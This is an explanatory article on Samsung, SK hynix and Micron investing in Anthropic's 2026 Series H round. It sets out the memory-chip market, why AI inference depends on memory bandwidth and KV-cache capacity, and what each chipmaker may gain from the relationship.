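# Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as investors in Anthropic's Series H

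## What was announced in May 2026 and who the three chipmakers are

In May 2026 Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and Micron, the three largest makers of computer memory, bought shares in Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Memory chips hold the data that a computer is working on. Anthropic badly needed these chips because AI models use a lot of memory, and the chips were scarce throughout 2026. The three investors sell most of the world's supply.

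The chipmakers invested in Anthropic through its Series H funding round. Start-ups label their successive sales of new shares with letters, and few get as far as H. *What's rarer than a unicorn?* (Roytburg, 2026) lists Facebook, Lyft, Discord and Slack among the companies that had done so. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to list on the stock market within months, so anyone who bought shares in May could expect them to have a public price fairly soon.

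### The round

Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Its valuation in February had been $380 billion. A post-money valuation is the company's value implied by the price of the new shares, including the cash just raised, so the pre-money valuation was $900 billion. Press comparisons with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, sometimes mixed the two measures. Lee's *Samsung, SK hynix back Anthropic in $65B round* compared the $965 billion with OpenAI's pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Moon's (2026) *Samsung, SK hynix invest in Anthropic as AI chip demand surges* used $852 billion, the valuation OpenAI reached in late March. Anthropic's valuation was higher than both figures.

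Four investment firms led the round: Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. Six more co-led it, and Anthropic named another 18 as significant investors, most of them venture funds, asset managers and state investment funds. The $65 billion included $15 billion from "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. They had promised that money earlier, so about $50 billion was new. Amazon accounted for $5 billion of the $15 billion. Anthropic did not say who supplied the other $10 billion, though Lee listed Google and Broadcom alongside Amazon's cloud business.

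Anthropic named the three chipmakers in a separate paragraph of its announcement, after the other investors, and called them "strategic infrastructure partners". It said their technologies play a "critical role in the world's supply of memory, storage ...", and that as demand for Claude grew, the relationships would "help us scale our compute reliably at the pace our customers need". Compute here means the chips and data centres on which Anthropic trains its models and serves its customers.

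In finance, a strategic investor is generally one that also does business with the company and invests partly for that reason, whereas a purely financial investor invests for the return on the shares. Amazon fits the definition too, since it is Anthropic's primary cloud provider as well as a shareholder. The May round was new in adding suppliers further down the chain, whose chips go into the machines that Amazon and others rent out.

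Anthropic disclosed very little else about them. It gave no amount for any of the three investments and no percentage of the company. It gave no volumes or prices for memory, and did not say that the chipmakers had set any output aside for it, or that it had promised to buy from them alone. On the announcement's wording it is not even certain that a purchase contract existed on 28 May. The contrast with the very next paragraph is striking, because there Anthropic listed its recent deals for computing capacity and put sizes on most of them: up to five gigawatts from Amazon, five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres. (Gigawatts measure the electricity a data centre can draw, the industry's usual shorthand for its size.)

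At a valuation of $965 billion, $50 billion buys about 5.2% of the company. The three chipmakers shared that with 28 other named investors, so their combined holding from the round must have been well below 5%.

### Memory, storage and logic

Logic chips perform computations. They include laptop processors and AI accelerators, which are built for the huge numbers of simple calculations that AI models require. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Many companies design logic chips, but few own the factories to make them. The rest hire a foundry, a business that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan is by far the largest foundry.

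DRAM is a computer's fast working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. In a normal server, the DRAM sits on separate modules some distance from the processor, which is a disadvantage for AI work. To make high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, manufacturers stack DRAM chips and place the stack right beside the accelerator, so that data moves between the two very fast. A chip at the bottom of each stack, called the "base die", connects the DRAM to the processor. The industry numbers its generations of HBM, and HBM4 began to replace HBM3E in 2026.

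NAND flash is slower and cheaper than DRAM and keeps its data without power. Solid-state drives (SSDs) are built from it. In Anthropic's sentence, "memory" most naturally means DRAM, including HBM, and "storage" means NAND flash.

All three chipmakers make both, so two of the three product types Anthropic named apply to all of them. The third, "logic chips", does not. Moon reported that the phrase drew particular attention in South Korea, because Samsung is the only one of the three with a foundry business, and readers there took it as a hint that Samsung might one day manufacture processors for Claude. That was speculation in May, but it was a reasonable reading, since Anthropic had no obvious need to mention logic chips when thanking three memory suppliers.

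### The three chipmakers

The three chipmakers together had 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to data from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A rival firm, Counterpoint, found the same shares after rounding, according to 박 (2026) in the Korean news site iNews24's article *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Counterpoint put China's CXMT fourth with 9%, up from 5% a year earlier.

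The HBM market is even more concentrated. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) divides all of it among these three companies, though its HBM figures run only to the second quarter. The table shows revenue shares, using TrendForce's data for DRAM and Counterpoint's for HBM.

| | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | DRAM share, Q3 2026 | HBM share, Q2 2026 | HBM share, Q2 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
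| Samsung | $72.8 billion | 37.8% | 33% | 15% |
| SK hynix | $55.3 billion | 28.7% | 50% | 64% |
| Micron | $39.8 billion | 20.6% | 18% | 21% |

Each of the three chipmakers passed a stock market value of $1 trillion in May 2026, the month of the round, according to Telecom Live's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone*. An investment of a few billion dollars would have been small relative to any of those values.

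Samsung Electronics, of South Korea, is the largest maker of both DRAM and NAND flash. It took 28% of world NAND revenue in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 권 (2026) in *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위*. Its foundry business sets it apart from the other two. Moon reported that the foundry ranked second in the world in 2025 but had only 7.2% of the market, 62.7 percentage points behind TSMC, and had lost money for several years. However, it has been winning more orders. Lee reported a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla, signed in July 2025, with production due to begin in Texas in 2027. Lee also reported work for Nvidia on a chip for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one.

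The foundry also helps Samsung's memory business. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, explained that Samsung makes the base die of its HBM4 in its own foundry, and that it made the DRAM layers above with a manufacturing process one generation newer than its competitors chose for their first HBM4. This was risky because a new process usually yields fewer working chips at the start, but it seems to have worked. Samsung began commercial shipments in February, and its HBM4 runs stably at 11.7 gigabits per second, compared with a maximum of 9.6 for HBM3E. Its share of HBM revenue rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter.

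SK hynix, the other South Korean company, built its position on HBM and dominated the HBM3E generation, but it had more trouble with HBM4. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that, according to TrendForce in June, problems with the chip's data signals had delayed customers' approval and pushed full production back to the third quarter. TrendForce also said that SK hynix had moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM in the meantime. In NAND flash, SK hynix ranks second, with 19% of revenue in the third quarter. DRAMeXchange, which publishes TrendForce's rankings, counts SK hynix's SSD business, Solidigm, as part of the group.

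SK hynix's share of the whole DRAM market fell from 39% to 26% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, even though its revenue grew by 214%, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. The market grew faster than SK hynix did. Counterpoint Research puts the growth in total DRAM revenue at 385% over the same year. SK hynix regained some share in the third quarter, when its DRAM revenue rose 43.4% from the previous quarter, the fastest growth of the three chipmakers.

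It is hard to say whether SK hynix still leads in HBM. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook it in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. If Micron kept its 18%, those figures would give Samsung about 44% of the market and SK hynix about 38%. But Bernstein inferred them from Korean export statistics, treating one province's exports as Samsung's and those of two others as SK hynix's, and a month's exports are only a rough guide to sales. Samsung made a more modest claim on its 29 October earnings call, saying that its HBM share appeared to have caught up with its DRAM share, which would mean about 38% (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속"*). On the same assumption about Micron, that leaves SK hynix in front with about 44%, though Samsung might have used the same words if its HBM share had risen above its DRAM share. Either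 way, little is left of the 49-point lead that SK hynix held over Samsung in mid-2025. For 2027, the bank UBS forecasts a near tie by volume, with 41% for Samsung and 39% for SK hynix.

Micron is the only American company of the three, and the smallest of them in both DRAM and HBM. Its share slipped in both markets during 2026, though its sales kept growing. Its second-quarter NAND flash revenue almost doubled from the previous quarter to $11.85 billion, according to DRAMeXchange, about half of Samsung's $23.06 billion. Micron's financial quarters end a month before the calendar ones, so Counterpoint's third-quarter NAND figures for the company cover June to August. When prices rise from month to month, this makes Micron look slightly smaller beside its rivals than it is.

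### Main events, May to December 2026

- 28 May: Anthropic announces the Series H and names Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as strategic infrastructure partners.
- 22 June: Micron announces a deal to supply Anthropic with memory and storage, and confirms its investment, in BNN Bloomberg's *Micron, Anthropic sign AI infrastructure supply agreement* (2026).
- 14 July: Zafar (2026), in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, relays a press report that Samsung's foundry has won an order for Anthropic's chips.
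- 22 July: AMD, a designer of AI accelerators, strikes a two-gigawatt chip deal with Anthropic and may invest up to $5 billion, according to Lilly (2026), in *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal*.
- 7 August: Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, reports that Anthropic is helping to design its own inference chip, with Samsung the reported manufacturer.
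- 29 October: Samsung tells investors that it has already sold all the HBM it will make in 2027.
- 5 November: 박's article on CXMT reports Counterpoint's estimate that world DRAM revenue reached about $200 billion in the third quarter, 369% more than a year earlier, mainly because prices rose.
- 1 December: Evertiq publishes TrendForce's forecast that DRAM contract prices, HBM included, will rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter.

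## Why Anthropic needs so much memory

When Micron announced its agreement with Anthropic in June 2026, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, gave a more specific reason than the May announcement had for wanting close ties with memory suppliers. In a statement published by BNN Bloomberg, he said memory and storage are "central to how efficiently we can train and serve Claude". The fuller text in Hartware's *Micron and Anthropic Announce Strategic Agreement to Scale Next-Generation AI Infrastructure* adds that the partnership would help Anthropic tune its memory and storage systems to its own workloads and secure supply.

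Executives are polite about their suppliers in joint press releases, so the remark is weak evidence on its own. But the technical reasoning behind it is sound, at least for serving customers. A modern accelerator can do arithmetic much faster than its memory can deliver the numbers, so whoever rents the accelerator also pays for the time it spends waiting for data.

### How a model generates text

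A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its abilities lie in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. To choose each new token, the accelerator runs the text through many layers of multiplications by these weights.

Reading a customer's prompt puts little strain on memory. The model processes all of the prompt's tokens together, a phase called prefill, so the accelerator can fetch a weight once and use it on thousands of tokens. The speed of its arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. When the model writes its answer, a phase called decoding, each token depends on the one before, so the accelerator has to fetch the weights again for every step and does very little arithmetic with each of them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes arithmetic units that sit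 idle during decoding for this reason.

The weights are only part of the data the accelerator reads from memory. At every layer, the model compares the new token with all the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a "key" and a "value". Recomputing these lists at every step would waste a lot of computation, so the server stores them in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and in the standard design the accelerator rereads all of it to produce the next token.

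This gives a simple lower bound on the time for one step:

time per step ≥ (bytes of weights read + bytes of KV cache read) / memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that an accelerator can read from its memory. Improving the arithmetic units does not raise this limit.

Operators ease the problem by batching, which means generating text for many conversations at once, so that one reading of the weights yields a token for each. But the conversations can't share their caches in the same way, so cache traffic keeps growing with both the number of conversations and their length, as *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) explains. The caches also take up space, which limits how many conversations fit in a batch. *FlashAccel* (2026), a proposal for new inference hardware, mentions that one Nvidia H100 could run the full version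 of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, only with batches smaller than eight.

So an accelerator needs bandwidth to generate quickly, and it needs capacity to spread the cost of each reading over enough paying customers.

### A worked example

Anthropic does not publish Claude's design, so the sums have to use an open model. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is large and has a conventional architecture. The standard formula for its cache is:

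bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are parallel comparisons within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of the list each one uses. Meta's specification lists 126 layers, eight key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the cache takes up 516,096 bytes per token, or about 0.52 MB. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, takes up about 52 GB.

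Now suppose the model runs on eight accelerators with 192 GB of HBM each, the amount in Google's Ironwood TPU. Together they hold 1,536 GB. The weights take 405 GB at 8 bits each, which leaves 1,131 GB, enough for 21 such conversations. A real system would fit somewhat fewer because it also needs working space.

Each Ironwood reads about 7.4 terabytes per second, so the eight together read 59. Reading the weights and all 21 caches takes at least 25 milliseconds, so no customer can get more than about 40 tokens per second, and the whole machine produces at most about 830. The arithmetic for the same step would take only one or two milliseconds at the chips' advertised peak speed, so their processing units are idle more than nine-tenths of the time while data arrives from memory.

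In this example, the machine could generate about 130 tokens per second for a single 100,000-token conversation. Batching 21 such conversations raises its total output only about six times, because each conversation adds another 52 GB to read.

Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense and cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to prospectus figures in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If each machine can hold more conversations in memory, Anthropic can earn more revenue from the same rental bill.

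### Can better software remove the need?

Llama may manage only 21 conversations because its design is old. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, is good evidence for this. For each token, it stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. Its 61 layers therefore need about 70 KB per token, less than a seventh of Llama's figure. The table compares the two models on the same eight accelerators, with 8-bit weights, 16-bit caches and conversations of 100,000 tokens.

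| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 405 GB | 671 GB |
| KV cache per conversation | 51.6 GB | 7.0 GB |
| Conversations that fit | 21 | 123 |
| Minimum time per step | 25 ms | 26 ms |
| Maximum output, all conversations | 830 tokens/s | 4,700 tokens/s |

The nearly sixfold increase in output from the same memory came from a change in the model's design alone, and it wasn't the first such gain. *PackKV* (2025), which proposes a compression method, cites a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama that needs 50 GB of cache for 100,000 tokens, compared with only 14 GB for its weights. Llama 3.1 405B has almost 60 times as many weights but needs about the same amount of cache, because its 128 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values. Without sharing, a conversation of that length would need over 800 GB.

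Quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, further reduces both the space the cache takes up and the memory traffic. An 8-bit cache would let 43 long conversations fit beside Llama's weights instead of 21. Other methods skip the parts of the cache that matter least. *HiKV* (2026) reports 7.17 times less traffic to external memory with an accuracy loss below 1%. However, HiKV relies on a purpose-built sorting circuit, which Anthropic can't add to the accelerators it already rents. The 7.17 figure also counts avoided reads, and the data skipped may still have to be stored.

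*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) shows that compressing the cache gives almost no speed-up below a certain context length, which depends on the hardware, because the weights account for most of the memory traffic. For Llama on these eight accelerators, the caches overtake the weights at about 785,000 tokens in total, or 37,000 tokens for each of 21 conversations, so compression would do little to speed up short chats.

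The model's weights also take up memory. DeepSeek-V3 divides most of its weights into "experts" and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. This reduces arithmetic much more than memory traffic, because different tokens use different experts. In each layer that has experts, a token goes to eight out of 256. If each token's experts were chosen at random, 123 conversations would use about 98% of the experts at every step. The accelerators would have to store the whole model and read nearly all of it.

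The bigger problem with the objection is that operators can fill the memory that software frees. In the table, both models fill all 1,536 GB. An operator with customers waiting will use the space for more conversations or longer ones, since either brings in money. Llama 2 could handle 4,096 tokens in 2023, and Llama 3.1 could handle 128,000 a year later. For a conversation of the maximum length, that increase of about 31 times outweighs the sixteenfold saving from shared keys and values and leaves the cache about twice its original size. Anthropic also has every reason to use methods like these already. If it does, its need for memory in 2026 already reflected the savings.

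Total demand for memory has so far kept growing even as software has changed the amount each conversation needs by large factors, but that growth is not guaranteed. A sixfold gain in efficiency is larger than many companies' annual growth, and if one arrived when customers' use was levelling off, Anthropic could have more memory than it needed.

### Training and long-running agents

Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving Claude's customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The argument from bandwidth therefore needs some care.

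Training takes far more memory per weight than serving does. A common training recipe uses 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and 12 for the optimiser, the procedure that decides the size of each adjustment. Llama 3.1 405B therefore needs about 6.5 TB, which fills 34 accelerators of 192 GB before they store any intermediate results. For serving, three of these accelerators would hold the model's 8-bit weights.

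But training is less sensitive to bandwidth. It processes many tokens together, as prefill does, and *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) makes the same comparison. Arithmetic often limits its speed. Training a large model also takes thousands of accelerators to do that arithmetic, which together have a great deal of HBM. If all research spending went on this kind of training, Brown's claim would be weaker for training than for serving.

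Modern training also involves a lot of text generation, though. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the developer trains it on the results. Each attempt, like each run of a safety or capability test, requires decoding, which is limited by memory bandwidth just as it is in a customer's conversation. Anthropic has not published how its research budget divides between generating text and adjusting weights, so it is unclear how much of this larger share is limited by bandwidth.

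Agents increase the memory needed for both kinds of generation. An agent such as Claude Code works on a task for minutes or hours, reading files and running commands, and most of what it reads stays in its context. A developer may also run several agents at once, each with its own cache. *TokenStack* (2026) lists three factors that multiply to give the total cache size: the cache per token, which grows with the size of the model; the length of each request's context; and the number of requests running together.

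Agents also stop and wait. While a test suite runs for five minutes, the agent generates nothing, and its cache (52 GB in the Llama example) sits idle in the data center's most expensive memory. The operator can leave the cache there and serve fewer people. It can also delete the cache and recompute it when the agent resumes, but for 100,000 tokens that would take all eight accelerators at least three seconds at full arithmetic capacity. The third option is to move the cache to cheaper memory.

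### Ordinary DRAM and SSDs

Operators usually move cache data from HBM to the cheaper, ordinary DRAM attached to the server's processor. Assuming each accelerator can read 50 GB per second from that DRAM, which is in line with current connections, the eight accelerators can retrieve a 52 GB cache in about 0.13 seconds, more than 20 times faster than recomputing it. *TokenStack* distinguishes a small "hot" set of frequently used cache data from a much larger body of cold data that mainly needs dense storage. Moving more of the cold data out leaves more HBM for conversations in progress.

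Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep old caches. It introduced prompt caching in 2024 and charged a tenth of the usual input price for text whose cache it still held. The discount makes sense only if storing the cache costs less than redoing the work. In the general practice that *FlashAccel* describes, servers keep the caches of finished requests in case a later one can reuse them. They evict old caches when memory runs out, so more memory means fewer evictions.

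Another reason agents need ordinary DRAM is that the browsers they open and the programs they test run on conventional processors. Anthropic said its agreement with Amazon covers Graviton, Amazon's conventional server processor, as well as the Trainium accelerators. Even machines built around accelerators contain a lot of ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's GB200 rack, with 72 GPUs, has 13.4 TB of HBM and up to 17 TB of ordinary low-power DRAM.

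SSDs store what doesn't fit in faster memory, including training data, caches that may not be used again for hours, and checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of a partly trained model that let a developer resume training after a failure. One full checkpoint of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up five or six terabytes.

Flash may also move closer to the accelerator. *FlashAccel* proposes using high-bandwidth flash, a stacked and much faster form of NAND, for inference. If that works, it could replace some HBM. It would do little to reduce Anthropic's dependence on the three chipmakers, since all of them make NAND, though that market has more competitors.

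### The accelerators Anthropic uses

Anthropic runs Claude on accelerators from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years on software that assigns each workload to a suitable chip, partly to depend less on any one supplier. The table gives approximate memory figures from the makers' published specifications. It includes an older and a newer Nvidia GPU because SpaceX's data centres contain several generations. The AMD figures were announced before deployment. The last column divides capacity by bandwidth.

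| Accelerator | HBM capacity | Memory bandwidth | Time to read all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 96 GB | 2.9 TB/s | 33 ms |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 29 ms |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 26 ms |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 23 ms |
| AMD MI450 series | 432 GB | 19.6 TB/s | 22 ms |

Capacity varies more than fivefold, but the last column hardly changes because designers have added capacity and bandwidth roughly in proportion. On any of these chips, an operator who fills the memory and reads all of it at each step can give each customer only about 30 to 45 tokens per second. The newer chips mainly let each machine handle more customers or longer conversations. An operator who wants faster answers has to leave some of the memory unread, so each accelerator handles fewer conversations and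 each conversation costs more.

Every chip in the table uses HBM, so Anthropic can make four accelerator designers compete for its business and still depend on the same three memory makers. *앤트로픽, 상장 앞두고 'HBM 공급 제약' 명시...SK하이닉스 등 3사 거명* (전, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged this in its amended listing documents of 10 November. Anthropic named the three companies, warned that their output might not meet demand in time, and listed ways it could lose out, such as other customers reserving capacity or signing exclusive contracts. The warning is specific and consistent with the chips' reliance on HBM, although companies list nearly every conceivable risk in such documents.

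Some accelerators don't use HBM. Cerebras, an American chip designer, makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps its working data in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the logic chip. This avoids the bandwidth problem, but SRAM takes up a lot of space. A Cerebras WSE-3 has 44 GB of it, so Llama's 8-bit weights would need ten wafers and the 21 long conversations another 25. The approach suits customers who will pay for speed, but it is a poor way to store a million long caches.

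### From gigawatts to petabytes

Anthropic and its partners usually measure their agreements in electricity or money, and seldom in memory. The largest agreements are below. The dollar figures for Amazon, Google and Microsoft are minimum commitments, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. They come from the amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The SpaceX figure is from Forlini.

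| Partner | Power | Money | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | up to 5 GW | at least $110.0 billion | Trainium2 to Trainium4, Graviton |
| Google, with Broadcom | 5 GW | at least $121.3 billion | next-generation TPUs |
| AMD | up to 2 GW | | MI450 series |
| SpaceX | | up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Nvidia GPUs |
| Microsoft | | at least $44.9 billion | cloud capacity |

The power and money figures in a row may not cover exactly the same contracts. The Amazon agreement runs for ten years, and Anthropic expected nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026. AMD plans to begin deploying its first gigawatt in the first half of 2027 (AMD, 2026).

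Anthropic is also leasing equipment for a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the buildings and power and Anthropic chooses more of the equipment inside. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. According to 전, the equipment includes accelerators, conventional processors and HBM, and Broadcom is one of the suppliers. Some of it may therefore overlap with the five gigawatts of TPUs.

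Outsiders' totals for Anthropic's computing deals depend on when they counted. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* covers the deals since October 2025. These came to 14.8 gigawatts, on top of one or two gigawatts reserved earlier, according to the summary in ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). By the amended filing of 10 November, purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within the 12 months after September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the breakdown. Gigawatts are a better basis than dollars for estimating memory, because the contracts bundle buildings, power and services in different proportions.

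If each accelerator needs 2 kW, including its share of the cooling, networking and conventional processors, one gigawatt runs 500,000 accelerators. With 192 GB of HBM each, they hold 96 million GB in total. If the HBM comes in 24 GB stacks, that is four million stacks.

Anthropic's own figures roughly support this estimate. In its Amazon announcement, Anthropic said it was using over one million Trainium2 chips, which were to form part of a Trainium fleet of nearly one gigawatt. At 96 GB each, one million chips also hold 96 petabytes. The estimate is therefore about right for current hardware and probably low for future hardware. If an MI450-series accelerator needs 3 kW in all, one gigawatt runs 333,000 of them, with 144 petabytes of memory in total.

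In the Llama and DeepSeek example, the accelerators work in groups of eight. Half a million accelerators, with 96 petabytes of memory in total, make 62,500 such groups. Together they could hold about 1.3 million conversations of 100,000 tokens at once if they ran Llama 3.1 405B, or about 7.7 million if they ran DeepSeek-V3. That is less capacity than it seems for a company whose customers leave agents running all day and whose researchers use most of the computing.

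At 96 petabytes per gigawatt, The Information's figure of 14.8 gigawatts would mean about 1,400 petabytes of HBM. Ordinary DRAM might add as much again, if the proportions in Nvidia's rack are typical. Several of the agreements set only maximum amounts, and the partners will deliver the machines over years, so Anthropic does not need all of this memory at once. Spread evenly over five years, the HBM would come to about 280 petabytes a year, or 12 million stacks. Some long contracts will also outlast their first accelerators, and each replacement will need new memory. Most of the memory will arrive inside computers that other companies own.

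## What the chipmakers hope to gain

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron already sold memory for Claude indirectly, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD buy HBM for the accelerators that Anthropic uses. A direct relationship has to give them something that those sales don't. Micron has publicly explained what it expects to gain. The clearest statement about SK hynix is one remark by its parent group's chairman, and accounts of Samsung's plans come mainly from the press.

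### Micron's agreement of 22 June

Micron announced its agreement with Anthropic three and a half weeks after the funding round. Micron's press release lists four parts: the supply of memory and storage, joint work on their design, the use of Claude inside Micron, and an investment in the Series H. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, said AI had "permanently elevated" the role of memory and storage, though all of the industry's past booms have ended.

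The supply agreement covers HBM, ordinary DRAM and SSDs, which make up Micron's whole range of data-centre products. Anthropic has only three possible sources of HBM but more choice in SSDs, so a contract for both could help Micron sell its SSDs. Neither company has said that one purchase depends on the other.

The length of the contract is less clear. The Next Web's *Micron and Anthropic sign a multi-year AI memory supply deal* and StorageReview's *Micron and Anthropic Form Strategic AI Infrastructure Partnership* both describe a contract of several years. Micron was vaguer, saying the agreement would help it support Anthropic's "multi-year growth trajectory", which describes Anthropic's growth rather than the contract. Several years is still a fair guess, since Tom Brown of Anthropic spoke in the same release of scaling "for the long term".

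BNN Bloomberg reported that Micron and Anthropic did not disclose the financial terms, and the Miami Herald noted that they gave no prices or volumes. Without volumes, outsiders can't tell whether Micron promised Anthropic a fixed amount of memory or just some priority over other customers.

The companies also did not explain who would take delivery. Anthropic mostly rents finished machines, and an accelerator's HBM is already inside the package when the machine reaches the data centre. Anthropic might buy HBM and pass it on to the firms that build its accelerators, or Micron might reserve some output for those firms on Anthropic's behalf. Under either arrangement, Micron could tell which of its HBM sales were for Claude. Ordinary DRAM and SSDs are simpler, because Anthropic can specify them for the equipment it leases.

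The joint engineering work may be more valuable to Micron than it sounds. The two companies plan to study how memory and storage perform across Anthropic's workloads, and they hope to improve speed, energy use and "token economics", roughly what each token costs to produce compared with what it earns. The trade publication StorageNewsletter took this to mean that Anthropic wants a say in the design of Micron's next HBM and SSDs. That goes further than the press release, in which Micron promised analysis, not new products, but it would be a natural next step.

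SSDs are a good example of why a chipmaker would want the data. Flash cells wear out as a computer writes to them, so manufacturers rate each drive by how many times a day its owner can fill it, usually over five years. Drives with higher ratings cost more. Suppose a server with eight accelerators has 240 TB of SSDs and saves the KV cache of one idle conversation to them every ten seconds. With Llama 3.1 405B, whose cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 52 GB, the server writes about 450 TB a day and fills its drives nearly twice. With DeepSeek-V3, whose cache for the same conversation takes up 7 GB, the server needs four days to fill them once. Many data-centre drives are rated for one fill a day, which is too low for the first model and more than enough for the second. Micron can do this calculation for open models but not for Claude, because Anthropic keeps the model's design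 secret and only Anthropic knows how often its agents stop and resume.

Micron is also Anthropic's customer. Its staff use Claude for coding and for agentic tasks in engineering, manufacturing and other functions, and the company expects to use it more. Micron reported "meaningful gains in productivity" but gave no figures, and a press release about a new partnership is unlikely to mention disappointments. Even small gains would be valuable. Micron has not claimed a specific increase in output, but if Claude helped it get 1% more saleable DRAM out of the same factories, the extra output would be worth about $400 million a quarter at late-2026 prices.

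### SK hynix and the request for supplies

In July, SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won said that Anthropic had asked SK hynix for supplies to make its own chips. He was speaking at an AI event in San Francisco, where he shared the stage with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (King, 2026, *SK chair says Anthropic asked for supplies to make its own chips*). Chey found it remarkable that an AI developer wanted to do this. King doesn't specify the supplies, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is by far the most likely, because SK hynix makes memory and almost every large accelerator needs HBM.

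Chey's remark is the best evidence that Anthropic's chip project is real. Other accounts rely on unnamed sources, but Chey runs the group that received the request and spoke in front of the man whose company made it.

SK hynix probably hopes mainly to gain a new kind of customer. It built its lead in HBM3E largely on sales to Nvidia, and by mid-2026 Samsung was catching up. Nvidia or Google chooses the memory in the GPUs and TPUs that Anthropic rents, but Anthropic would choose the memory for its own accelerator. A chipmaker that helps at the design stage has a good chance of being the first supplier that Anthropic approves, and an established supplier is hard to replace. This explanation is an inference from how the market works, and King's report contains no such reasoning from Chey.

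SK Group also had a stake in Anthropic well before the Series H, through its mobile operator, SK Telecom, which first invested in 2023 (Lee, 2026). *Anthropic's record IPO* (Lee, 2026) lists SK hynix and Samsung among the Korean companies that stood to profit from the November listing, because Anthropic planned to spend part of the proceeds on computing, which would raise demand for HBM. That spending does raise demand, but it does so for every HBM maker, whether or not it owns Anthropic shares.

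Amodei reportedly said that Anthropic had also signed supply agreements with Samsung and SK hynix. These agreements are less certain than the Micron contract, which both companies announced. King mentions a request to SK hynix but no signed agreement, even though Amodei was on stage. Both accounts could be right, since SK hynix might have agreed to supply memory for one purpose while still discussing another. But a supply agreement might not specify volumes. In its November filing, Anthropic still warned that the three chipmakers might not produce enough for it in time, so any agreements it had by then did not remove that risk.

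### Samsung and the custom chip

Samsung could gain more from Anthropic than SK hynix or Micron, because it could manufacture the processor as well as the memory. Speculation that it might do so began with the words "logic chips" in Anthropic's May announcement. Lee, reporting on the funding round at the time, described the investment as likely groundwork for a deal to design or manufacture Anthropic's AI chips.

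More definite reports followed in July. On 2 July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* that the project was at an early stage and that Anthropic had not committed to a design. The next day, 박 (2026) wrote in *앤스로픽, 삼성전자 2나노 검토…AI 칩 생산 논의* that the story came from the news site The Information and that Anthropic was considering Samsung's 2-nanometre process.

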